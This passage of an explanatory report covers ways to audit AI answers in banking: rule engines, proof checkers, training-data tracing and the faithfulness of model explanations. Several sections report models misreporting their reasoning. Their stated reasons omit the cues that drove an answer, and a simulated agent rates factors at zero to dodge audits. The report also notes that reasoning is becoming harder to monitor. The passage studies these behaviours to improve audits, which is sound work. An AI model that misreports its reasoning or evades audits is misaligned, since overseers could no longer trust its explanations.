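| By calling prepared tools | 58% | 63% | 77% |
| By calling tools and writing new rules | 50% | 65% | 78% |

Most of the improvement came from the prepared tools. Letting GPT-4o write rules as well raised its score from 63% to 65%, a difference of about six questions that could be chance. Llama did worse when it wrote rules, because many of them were valid Vadalog but had the wrong meaning.

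Rules helped more on a second set of questions, where some answers required counting across as many as 1,000 entities. On questions involving up to 50 relations, the model got about 35% exactly right with retrieval into the prompt, about 55% with tools, and at least 63% with tools and rules. The retrieval system still performed poorly when it retrieved 1,000 records instead of ten, because the model had to count them itself rather than use a rule engine, which counts exactly.

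This test compares ways of using one graph, so it doesn't show whether a graph works better than the original filings, which may contain details missing from the graph. The first set of questions also came from templates, and analysts' own questions are probably harder to translate. But both models are well behind current ones, which should write better rules.

Even so, an auditable answer can easily be wrong. The best system failed on more than a fifth of the questions by the most generous measure, and it left a replayable trace for each failure. The system checks the syntax of a new rule before running it, but not whether the rule means what the analyst asked.

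The published trace for Bank Gamma seems to contain a weak rule. To add up what the fund's companies owe, the model wrote a rule that keeps the controller and the amount but drops the borrower's name. The total of $24.6 million is right because the two borrowers owe different amounts, $11.5 million and $13.1 million. If each had owed $12 million, the two facts would have been identical. Vadalog belongs to the Datalog family of engines, which normally store identical facts only once, so the total would have been $12 million, or 15% of the bank's capital. The true total of $24 million would have been 30%, above the 25% limit. The control rules avoid this problem by recording the company through which each share is held. An experienced programmer could spot the problem in the trace, but a bank examiner probably would not.

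### Graph-based retrieval

Many products that combine a language model with a knowledge graph don't run any rules. Graph-based retrieval, often called GraphRAG, is retrieval-augmented generation with triples in the prompt instead of passages of text. An analyst can check each triple more easily than a long passage of a filing, but the model may still fail to use a triple or add up the shares incorrectly.

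Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, argue that KG-RAG systems lack a way to show how individual facts contributed to an answer. Their method works like LIME, but removes triples instead of altering parts of an image, and gives each triple a weight.

In the case of A, B and C, removing any one of the three ownership facts should change the answer to no. If it doesn't, the model was not applying the rule to the facts it received. In other cases, removing one fact at a time can mislead. Suppose A owns 45% of C and controls two companies that each own 10% of C. Removing either 10% stake leaves A with 55%, so a tester might conclude that neither stake mattered, but removing both leaves 45% and A loses control. The weights are also an estimate of the model's behaviour, whereas the rule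 engine's table records the actual calculation.

### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee of all these systems, but only about the exact statement someone gives it. Lean, a widely used checker, accepts this short proof that two separate shareholders can't both hold a majority:

```
theorem one_majority (a b : Nat)
    (total : a + b ≤ 100) (ha : a > 50) : ¬ (b > 50) := by omega
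```

The three pairs of brackets after the theorem's name state the assumptions that a and b are whole numbers, that they total at most 100, and that a is more than 50. The conclusion, ¬ (b > 50), is that b is not more than 50. The word "omega" calls a built-in procedure that constructs a proof for this kind of arithmetic, and Lean's core program then checks the proof. An auditor who trusts the checker doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether a person or a language model.

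She does have to read the statement. This one covers only whole numbers, so it leaves out a shareholder with 50.4%, who also has a majority. A worse mistake would be typing 10 instead of 100. The assumptions would then contradict each other, because a can't be more than 50 if a and b total at most 10. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept the theorem without flagging the mistake, even though the theorem would no longer cover any possible company.

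For a bank, proofs are probably most useful for testing the rules themselves, for example to show that they never name two unconnected companies as controllers of the same customer. A proof can't establish that A owns 25% of C. It is also a poor explanation for most readers, because a complete proof spells out steps a person would skip, and a model that summarises it may leave out the important ones.

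### What people still have to check

The model can mistranslate a question before any program runs. If the analyst asks who controls C and the model writes a query for anyone who *owns* more than half of it, the database will correctly return nobody. The system can help catch such errors by restating the query in plain language for the analyst to correct, but she has to notice the difference between owning and controlling.

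Experts also make mistakes when they turn law into rules. The two papers by Baldazzi and colleagues cover "close links", which determine whether one company may guarantee another's credit in certain transactions. Both describe the test in words as a stake of at least 20%. The rules in the demonstration paper use ≥ 0.2, but those in the longer paper use > 0.2, which excludes a stake of exactly 20%. The second version is probably a misprint, but an engine would apply either one without reporting an error. A bank can at least have a lawyer review a rule once and then use it for every customer.

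Another weak point is that the model chooses which facts to look up. In the Bank Gamma case, it looked for a common owner because the two borrowers, NeuralLinker and DeepLogic, had similar profiles. If the fund had owned a software company and a bakery, the model might not have looked, and each loan would have passed. The log would contain no search for owners, but an auditor would have to notice that. Requiring the search for every large borrower would be safer. *VADAOrchestra* already has a similar requirement for other data. Its tools have declared dependencies, so the model can't calculate an exposure without fetching both loans and credit lines.

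A "no" is harder to explain than a "yes". The engine derives that A controls C, but a "no" for some other company means only that the engine didn't find enough shares. To justify a "no", the system should list every stake it found and give the total, and someone still has to consider whether the graph is missing a stake.

Some questions don't fit the schema. The control rules assume one vote per share, so they can give the wrong answer if C has issued shares without votes. They also can't detect control through a shareholders' agreement or a right to appoint directors, unless someone adds relations and rules for those. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) rate graphs with a fixed schema high for precise queries but low for tolerating noisy data, and rate text the other way round. They propose storing each fact with its source, its status and the conditions under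 which it holds. This would help with non-voting shares, but not much with deciding whether a customer's account of his wealth is credible, because nobody can write that judgement as a short list of rules.

Finally, someone has to check the wording. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning in finance and law, uses fixed templates to put its derivations into words, and states that its formal guarantee does not cover this step. A template can mislead, as when Baldazzi and colleagues' glossary produces "A owns 0.56 shares of B", which literally means about half of one share. An editor can correct that phrase once for all future explanations. But when a language model writes the final answers, each may contain a different mistake, so the bank should print the derived facts and figures next to each answer.

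## Can an answer be traced to the model's training data?

A rule engine can list the ownership record behind each step of its answer. A language model that answers from its parameters can't list its sources this way, because training doesn't record which document changed which parameters. Tracing an answer afterwards requires a copy of the training data and a way to link the answer to particular documents in it. One method is to search the data for the answer's words, and another is to estimate how the answer would change if the developer had left a document out. The two methods often identify different documents.

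### Searching for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its OLMo models along with the text it trained them on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches all of this text for phrases from a model's answer. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all that for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For the text "Alder owns Cedar, Birch owns Elm", the sorted entries begin with "Alder owns", "Birch owns", "Cedar, Birch", "Elm", "owns Cedar" and "owns Elm". Because the list is sorted, a program can find "owns Cedar" by repeatedly halving it, and about 40 halvings are enough for a trillion tokens. If a phrase isn't in the list, the entry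 that shares the most opening words with it is next to where the phrase would have been. One lookup from each position in the answer therefore finds the longest match that starts there.

The tool then keeps the phrases made of the rarest words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, the process without the final ranking took an average of 4.46 seconds for an answer of 458 tokens. The machine had 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of disk and no graphics chips. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

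If OLMo answers that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can click on the sentence, see web pages that contain the same words, and judge whether those pages are reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn that the pages are neither citations nor proven causes of the answer. In another example, OLMo solved a competition problem that involved choosing four things from ten, and its calculation of 210 appeared word for word in the training data. This match doesn't show whether the model memorised the line or worked it out.

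Matching also misses facts that the model has reworded. If a filing lists "Birch (22%)" among Cedar's shareholders, the answer "Birch owns 22% of Cedar" shares no long phrase with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness with code. When the testers renamed variables, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for longer snippets, because each new name broke the match.

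An auditor can tell from a match that certain words were in the training data, and usually which web page they were on. This helps when investigating errors. If GPT-3's training data had been public, for example, Razniewski and colleagues could have searched it for pages that might explain why the model placed Turing's death in Warrington. But the auditor can't conclude that the model relied on a matching page, or infer from the lack of a match that a fact was absent from the data.

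### Estimating a document's influence

The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to train the model again without it. Nobody can do this for every document, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the result from the model they already have. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and q is a question together with the model's answer. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how quickly the loss changes as that parameter increases. H, the Hessian, is a square table showing how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Multiplying H⁻¹ by ∇L(z) estimates the direction and relative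 size of the shift in the parameters if the model were trained without z. The ᵀ means multiplying this shift by ∇L(q), entry by entry, and adding up the results. A positive score means the answer would be less likely without the document. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the estimated change in the loss on q if z were removed.

The document that most influences an answer may not be the one that states the fact, as a made-up model with two parameters shows. The model answers that Birch owns part of Cedar, and the gradient for this answer is (1, 1). Birch's filing, which states the fact, has the gradient (2, 0). A news story that mentions Cedar but not Birch has the gradient (0, 1). The curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, because many websites carry copies of the filing and these copies keep the first parameter from changing much. Multiplying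 the gradients and dividing by the curvature gives the filing a score of 1 × 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and the news story a score of 1 × 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The news story has twice the influence because the copies would keep the answer much the same if the filing were removed.

Real models require drastic approximations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, so H may have no inverse. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to each parameter's curvature. Damping of 1 changes the scores in the example to 0.4 and 0.5. The crudest methods leave out H, which in the example would put the filing first by 2 to 1. A more careful method, EK-FAC, approximates each layer's part of H separately, using two much smaller tables.

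The gradients also take up a lot of storage. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) estimate that one document's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. They compress it to a much shorter list of numbers and store little more than each number's sign, which can take less than 16 kilobytes.

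### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of tracing 5,415 facts to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. BM25, a standard keyword search, found a passage stating the fact among its top ten results 84.5% of the time. TrackStar, their method for estimating which training passages influenced the model's output, did so 51.5% of the time.

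They then gave the model one more training step on each of these passages. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for those from the keyword search. This test may undervalue passages that state a fact the model has already learned well, since one more training step on them changes little.

Some of the influential passages suggest that the model was guessing. It correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name was also Alemayehu. The model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. An auditor would want to know that a correct answer may have been a guess. Other results were probably noise. For example, the top passage for the answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit advertised a podcast about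 comics. The gap narrowed as the models got larger, so it may be smaller in today's best models.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by training a small model on Wikipedia, then training another without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one part if that part was not too common. The first model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the data right, and the second got only 261 of those 660 wrong. For the other 400 or so, the second model presumably relied on related facts, general patterns or sentences that the filter missed. Such answers may have no single source for an auditor to find.

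For the 261 lost facts, a good method should have identified the deleted sentences. But only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned one. Some of the sentences that mentioned one part had also been deleted, so not all of them were errors.

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues estimated that how often two names appeared together in the training data influenced the predictions of the 32 older models they studied. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" because so many pages mention both, even if every page is accurate and none says he was born there.

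Reasoning is even harder to trace to a source. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answers to factual questions often appeared in the most influential training documents, but the answers to simple mathematical problems usually did not. For the mathematical problems, those documents tended to demonstrate a method, for instance with a formula or code. If a model infers that Keller controls Cedar, the most influential documents may be worked examples about other companies.

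### Do the estimates match actual retraining?

Two studies compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to test predictions about removing groups of passages. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated a short training run on a set of 512 passages 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The table shows how closely the rankings of predicted and actual effects agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

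| Method | GPT-2, groups removed (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, one removed (*dattri-LLM*) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, one removed | OLMo-3-7B, one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.83 | too large to run | too large to run |
| AdamW-influence | not tested | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.28 | too large to run |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

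The first three methods follow a document's effect through the training run, in varying detail, while EK-FAC and TrackStar need only the finished model. The most accurate methods are therefore the hardest to apply to a model that someone else has already trained. The second study was probably an easier test for most methods, because its training run had only 16 updates and each repeat differed from the original run only in the missing passage.

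Ordinary training also involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees the documents. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found, with a small network, that this randomness hid the effect of removing one example unless the researchers averaged over many training runs. So if a model retrained once without a document gives a different answer, that is only weak evidence that removing the document caused the change.

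Checking influence scores also takes a lot of computing time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), calculating the scores took 190 hours of processor time. Training 275 small models, most of them to check the scores, took about 5,700 hours on faster processors.

Influence estimates are more useful for large groups of text. Quirke and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on biosecurity material, then repeated the training without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC had scored as most influential. The model's loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. A developer could use such a result to find out what kind of text gave a model an ability or unwanted behavior. An auditor examining one answer about one customer could investigate a high-scoring document, but the score doesn't establish that the document caused the answer.

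### The largest models tested so far

The computing resources needed for text matching depend on the amount of training text and hardly at all on model size. Ai2 has since extended OLMoTrace to Olmo 3-Think, another model with 32 billion parameters, according to an announcement quoted by the blogger Willison.

Researchers have applied influence methods to larger models, but usually with only a sample of the training data. Anthropic's *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. *LoRIF* (2026) tested its method on the 70-billion-parameter open model Apertus and described repeated retraining at that scale as infeasible. Chang and colleagues did search the entire training set of their 8-billion-parameter model, using an 87-terabyte index of compressed gradients.

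The largest run, in *dattri-LLM*, used a Qwen model with 110 billion parameters, but it was a speed test on 512 passages of 512 tokens each. With EK-FAC, four Nvidia H200 processors handled 5.6 passages a second. At that rate, they would need about 50 years to process a training set as large as OLMo's. If the work divided evenly, 4,000 such processors could finish in under three weeks, so a leading laboratory could do it, though not for routine audits.

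### What customers can do

Customers of closed models can't use text matching, which requires the training data, or influence estimation, which also requires the parameters. The supplier has the data and the parameters and could offer tracing as a service, but the results might expose copyrighted or personal material in its data. A bank can download the parameters of models such as Llama and Qwen and calculate gradients for an answer, but it lacks the training documents to compare them with.

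The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary includes the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. An auditor might learn from such a summary that the supplier collected pages from a company register's website. She won't learn whether Birch's filing was among them, let alone whether it affected an answer. If the summary gives the date data collection ended, she can at least rule out filings published later.

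A bank has more options if it trains an open model further on its own documents. It can search those documents, save the intermediate versions of the model that the better influence methods need, and calculate which documents most influenced the answer. It can also repeat the training several times without Birch's filing and see whether the answer changes.

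## Do the reasons given for an answer match how the model reached it?

Deleting Birch's filing from the prompt and asking again takes seconds, and even a customer of a closed model can do it, whereas retraining the model without the filing requires the training documents and a lot of computing time. Several widely used methods also change the input, record what happens to the output, and infer which parts of the input mattered. An analyst can also ask the model for its reasons, but its reply is only more text from the same model.

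### Different explanations from the same four runs

Suppose a bank uses a model to score, from 0 to 1, how credible a customer's account of his wealth is, and accepts scores above 0.6. The customer says he sold a business in 2019. His file contains a contract for the sale and a bank statement that shows a large deposit in the same month. A tester runs the model with and without each fact:

| Facts in the prompt | Score |
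|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Contract only | 0.7 |
| Deposit only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 |

A large unexplained deposit lowers the score by itself because it looks suspicious, but it raises the score when considered with the contract because it then suggests that the buyer paid.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. Without the deposit, the score would be 0.7 and the bank would still accept the customer's account, but without the contract, it would be 0.4 and the bank would reject it. The explanation is therefore the contract. There is often more than one counterfactual. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a mortgage applicant who would have succeeded with 15% less debt. She might also have succeeded with a higher income, and the lender chooses which to tell her.

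SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) instead divides the whole change in the score, from 0.5 to 0.8, among the facts. It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings. The program adds the facts in every possible order and averages the effect of each:

- If the contract comes first, it adds 0.2, and the deposit then adds 0.1.
- If the deposit comes first, it subtracts 0.1, and the contract then adds 0.4.

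The contract's credit is (0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.3, and the deposit's is (0.1 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0. The credits always add up to the total change, which makes them easy to check. But the deposit changes the score in both cases and still gets no credit, because the two effects cancel out. The deposit would have counted against the customer if he had lost the contract, but an auditor who saw only the 0 would conclude that the model had ignored it.

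LIME, which an earlier section described for X-rays, deletes parts of a text at random and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit. Suppose the full file counts as 1, a file with one fact missing as ½, and a file with both missing as ¼. The fit then gives the contract a weight of 0.33 and the deposit 0.03. If all four versions counted equally, the weights would be 0.3 and 0, as with SHAP. Removing one fact at a time from the full file would give the contract 0.4 and the deposit 0.1.

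All these figures correctly summarize the same four runs, so an auditor needs to know the method and its settings before she can interpret a figure. She should ask for the runs themselves when there are few enough to read.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which SHAP was one of the two methods that British financial firms used most. They quote a model explanation for an insurance customer, which attributes 40% of the influence on her premium to her driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to her location. Such a list is easy to read, but it can't show that the effect of one fact depends on another, as the effect of the deposit does. They also warn that a small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

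### What goes wrong with long texts

Two facts require four runs, and each further fact doubles the number. Twenty facts require about a million runs and thirty about a billion, and a customer's file can easily contain hundreds of facts. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider exact Shapley values infeasible for a tester on a limited budget. Practical software estimates them from a sample of the combinations. Changing one factor at a time takes far fewer runs but misses interactions, as the earlier example of the two 10% stakes showed. Zhang and colleagues add that LIME and a simpler version of SHAP share this limitation.

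The tester also has to decide whether to remove single words or whole sentences. Deleting single words leaves fragments such as "Birch owns of Cedar", and a model's response to broken text may reveal little about its response to a real filing. Deleting whole sentences avoids this problem but may remove several facts at once.

These methods also need a number to track. For a yes-or-no question, a tester can use the probability of "yes", if the supplier reveals it. Otherwise she has to repeat each run and count how often the answer changes. With only three repeats, a deletion that reverses the answer half the time has a one-in-four chance of seeming to reverse it always or never. A five-page credit memo has no obvious number to track.

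Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once, so a list of weights for 500 sentences would not help most readers. The tester can group the text into a few facts, as in the contract and deposit example, but her grouping then determines which effects readers can see.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A self-explanation is easy to read because the model writes it in ordinary language. But the model generates this text like any other, without a separate record of its calculations to draw on. Reasons written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Many current models also write out reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text can affect the answer. But the model may already have been almost certain to give that answer before it wrote the first step, in which case the steps had little effect.

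The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls models' self-explanations "questionably faithful", partly because models tend to agree with their users and can write coherent but misleading reasons. It also questions whether existing tests can establish faithfulness, since explanations, like answers, can vary from one run to the next.

The best-known tests check whether a model's explanation mentions a cue that influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts that biased models towards particular answers, and found that the models' explanations often left these features out. In 2025, Anthropic gave hints to models that write out their reasoning, and the reasoning often failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. These results showed that fluent reasoning can omit what decided an answer, but they are less informative about current models,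 which follow such cues less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a "vanishing signal problem", because a test that relies on a model's mistakes can't work once the model no longer makes them. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful.

A more general test inserts a phrase into the input and checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the phrase. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions a phrase that changed the decision or omits one that didn't. Over many cases, it measures faithfulness as the correlation between the decision changing and the explanation mentioning the phrase. Suppose a tester inserts a phrase into 100 loan applications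 and 20 decisions change. If the explanations mention the phrase in 15 of those 20 cases and in 10 of the other 80, the correlation is 0.58, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean that mentioning the phrase was unrelated to its effect.

The paper uses the same idea to train models, rewarding them for mentioning an inserted phrase when it influenced their answer and for leaving it out when it didn't. This might make their explanations more faithful in general, or it might only teach them to mention the kinds of phrase that testers insert. Training for clear reasoning can also reduce accuracy, which a later section covers.

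Even perfectly faithful reasoning helps only when the model writes it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Can a reader predict the model's next answer?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations make its behavior in similar cases easier to predict, as they should if they reveal how the model decides. The 18 models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, which were recent in early 2026 but are no longer the strongest.

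The questions came from seven public datasets. Models had to judge, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, whether breast cancer will return, or whether an employee will soon leave. One dataset contained moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of people. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a counterfactual, which in the six datasets of ordinary records is another real case that differs in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.
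3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case and the answer, and predicts how the first model will answer the counterfactual. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
4. The first model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Using real records avoids the odd or impossible cases that earlier tests created by inserting random words or letting a model make up changes. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset, 7,000 in all, and averaged the results over five predictors.

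Their measure is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG. Simulatability means how well someone can predict a model's behaviour.

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 78%, the NSG is 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 27%, which means the explanations removed about 27% of the errors. A score of 100% would mean that they removed all of them, 0% that they didn't help, and a negative score that they made predictions worse.

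Explanations helped for all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger Qwen 3 models did better than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. The subject mattered more, with the NSG averaging 42.8% across all models for diabetes and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas.

Some of the remaining prediction errors occur because models give different answers to the same question, which no explanation could fix. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, but the actual NSG was 35.6%. Most of the shortfall from 100% therefore has other causes, such as vague or unfaithful explanations and weak predictors.

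### Misleading explanations and outside explainers

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors wrongly predict the model's answer to the counterfactual after reading it. Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, including 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. If the rate were the same on its own cases, a bank that used GPT-5.2's explanations to predict how the model would treat similar customers might be badly misled about one time in thirteen.

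In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Its stated principle would have required continuing straight again, but a preference for saving women would explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A single pair of answers could be due to chance, so an auditor would want to repeat each question several times before accusing a model of bias.

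In the other datasets, misleading explanations seldom seemed to conceal a socially sensitive factor. For income predictions, the rate of misleading explanations rose when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. For breast cancer, it rose by 83% when the cases differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. It did not rise when they differed in degree of malignancy, although that factor affected the models' answers most. The models appear to have had more trouble explaining how they used some medical facts than others, and a doctor would not guess this from the explanations.

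The gains might simply reflect that any sensible explanation helps a predictor. To find out, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family:

| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
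| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The evidence is good, but the advantage is small. Explanations from an outsider given only the question and the answer provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. So predictors probably learned mostly how a capable model tends to reason about heart disease or income, and little that was specific to the model explaining itself.

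### Is predicting behaviour enough?

*Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to be consistent with their own explanations, holds that an explanation is useful if it helps an outsider predict what the model will do. In its example, a model accurately explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". The policy is silly, but a tester who knows it can tell exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little. A bank that wants to use a model for its next thousand customers needs this kind of knowledge.

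However, a false explanation can also help a reader predict a model's decisions. A lender's model might refuse people from certain postcodes but give low income as the reason. If most people in those postcodes have low incomes, a reader who believes the explanation will usually predict the model's decisions correctly. But an applicant who gets a large pay rise and stays in her flat will be refused again. The explanation would also fail the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard, which requires an explanation of the principles the company actually applied.

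A tester can expose the false explanation with cases in which income and postcode don't vary together. Mayne and colleagues' method includes some such cases, because its pairs often differ in only one or two features. A good score therefore rules out another explanation of the model's behaviour only if that explanation would have led to different predictions in the cases tested. It cannot show that the model followed the steps it described.

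A faithful explanation can also fail the test. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram. The next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A predictor that fully understands the model's reasoning can still predict the wrong answer if it doesn't know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

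Another problem with using language models as predictors is that they can score well without seeing an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026) asked four language models to predict the outputs of small programs that classify texts, for example by profession or emotion. The classifier had mislabelled half the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored over 70% without seeing any explanation or any example of the classifier's behaviour. They must therefore have predicted at least 40% of its errors, presumably because the same texts are hard for both.

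Explanations did little to improve the predictors' scores. On one set of texts, about dentists, physicians and surgeons, the average score was 71.2% with either a good explanation, which connected "dentist" with words such as "teeth", or a poor one, which connected it with "professor". When the researchers hid the category names to force the predictors to use the explanations, the best score went to a dummy explanation that revealed the hidden names but contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

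Mayne and colleagues' measure partly guards against this, because it subtracts how well the predictor does without the explanation. The results with other models' explanations suggest that the predictors could still have gained from a general reminder of how to think about the case. Future tests should always include explanations from an outside model for comparison. The method is also limited to questions with a fixed choice of answers, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average score cannot give the worst-case guarantee that a hospital or bank might want.

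### Choosing which stated factors to check

An auditor can ask a model to rate how much each factor influenced its answer, then change the factors to check the ratings. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up hiring decision. One candidate is a 28-year-old White man with three years of experience who arrives on time. The other is a 35-year-old Black woman with five years of experience who arrives five minutes late. The job requires punctuality and strong qualifications, and the model picks the man.

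| Factor | Model's rating | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 |
| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 |
| Race, gender and age | 0.1 | 0 |
| Experience | 0.0 | 0 |

The measured influence is the share of changes to a factor that reverse the answer. For example, dropping the requirement for punctuality reverses the answer, but replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" does not. The model's score is 1 minus the average squared error. Here the squared errors are 0.01, 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, which average 0.2, so the score is 0.8.

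A model that rated every factor 0.5 would always score at least 0.75, because no rating could be wrong by more than 0.5. Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial models, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found average scores of 0.965 on school mathematics problems, 0.783 on questions about several passages of text, 0.709 on questions designed to reveal social bias, and 0.458 on questions that require unstated steps of reasoning. On the last two kinds of question, the models would have scored higher on average by rating every factor 0.5.

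To check the ratings for 800 questions, with three changes to each factor, the study needed about 14,000 runs per model. An auditor who can't afford that many will probably check only the factors that the model rated as important. Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that if the model's score depends on the audit, this rewards the model for rating factors at zero, because a high rating leads to a check that may go badly by chance. When they simulated an agent that always maximises its score, it rated 36.9% of factors at zero to avoid checks. When they gave the agent a bonus for each factor that it reported and the auditor checked, it exaggerated factors with no influence instead.

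The remedy is to choose some checks without looking at the ratings. When the auditor reserved 10% of the checks for this, about 98% of the simulated agent's ratings were truthful, at no extra cost.

Real models behaved like the simulated agent when the researchers gave them a table of the rewards for each option, but much less so when they had to work out the rewards themselves. Deliberate concealment is therefore mainly a risk if developers train models on audit results. Independent checks are worthwhile even without that risk, because an auditor who tests only the factors a model mentions would not discover that it also relied on an applicant's race.

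### True reasons that leave the applicant refused

An explanation can be accurate and still give an applicant useless advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) examines cases in which fixed rules refuse a request and a language model writes only the explanation. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets over $100,000 and also owns a suitable home, either of which is enough to bar it. Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family spends down its savings and reapplies, the agency will still refuse it because of the home.

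A test that changes one fact at a time would assign no importance to either, because changing either one alone does not reverse the refusal. SHAP would more sensibly give the two facts equal importance, but the family would still need someone to tell them that both must change.

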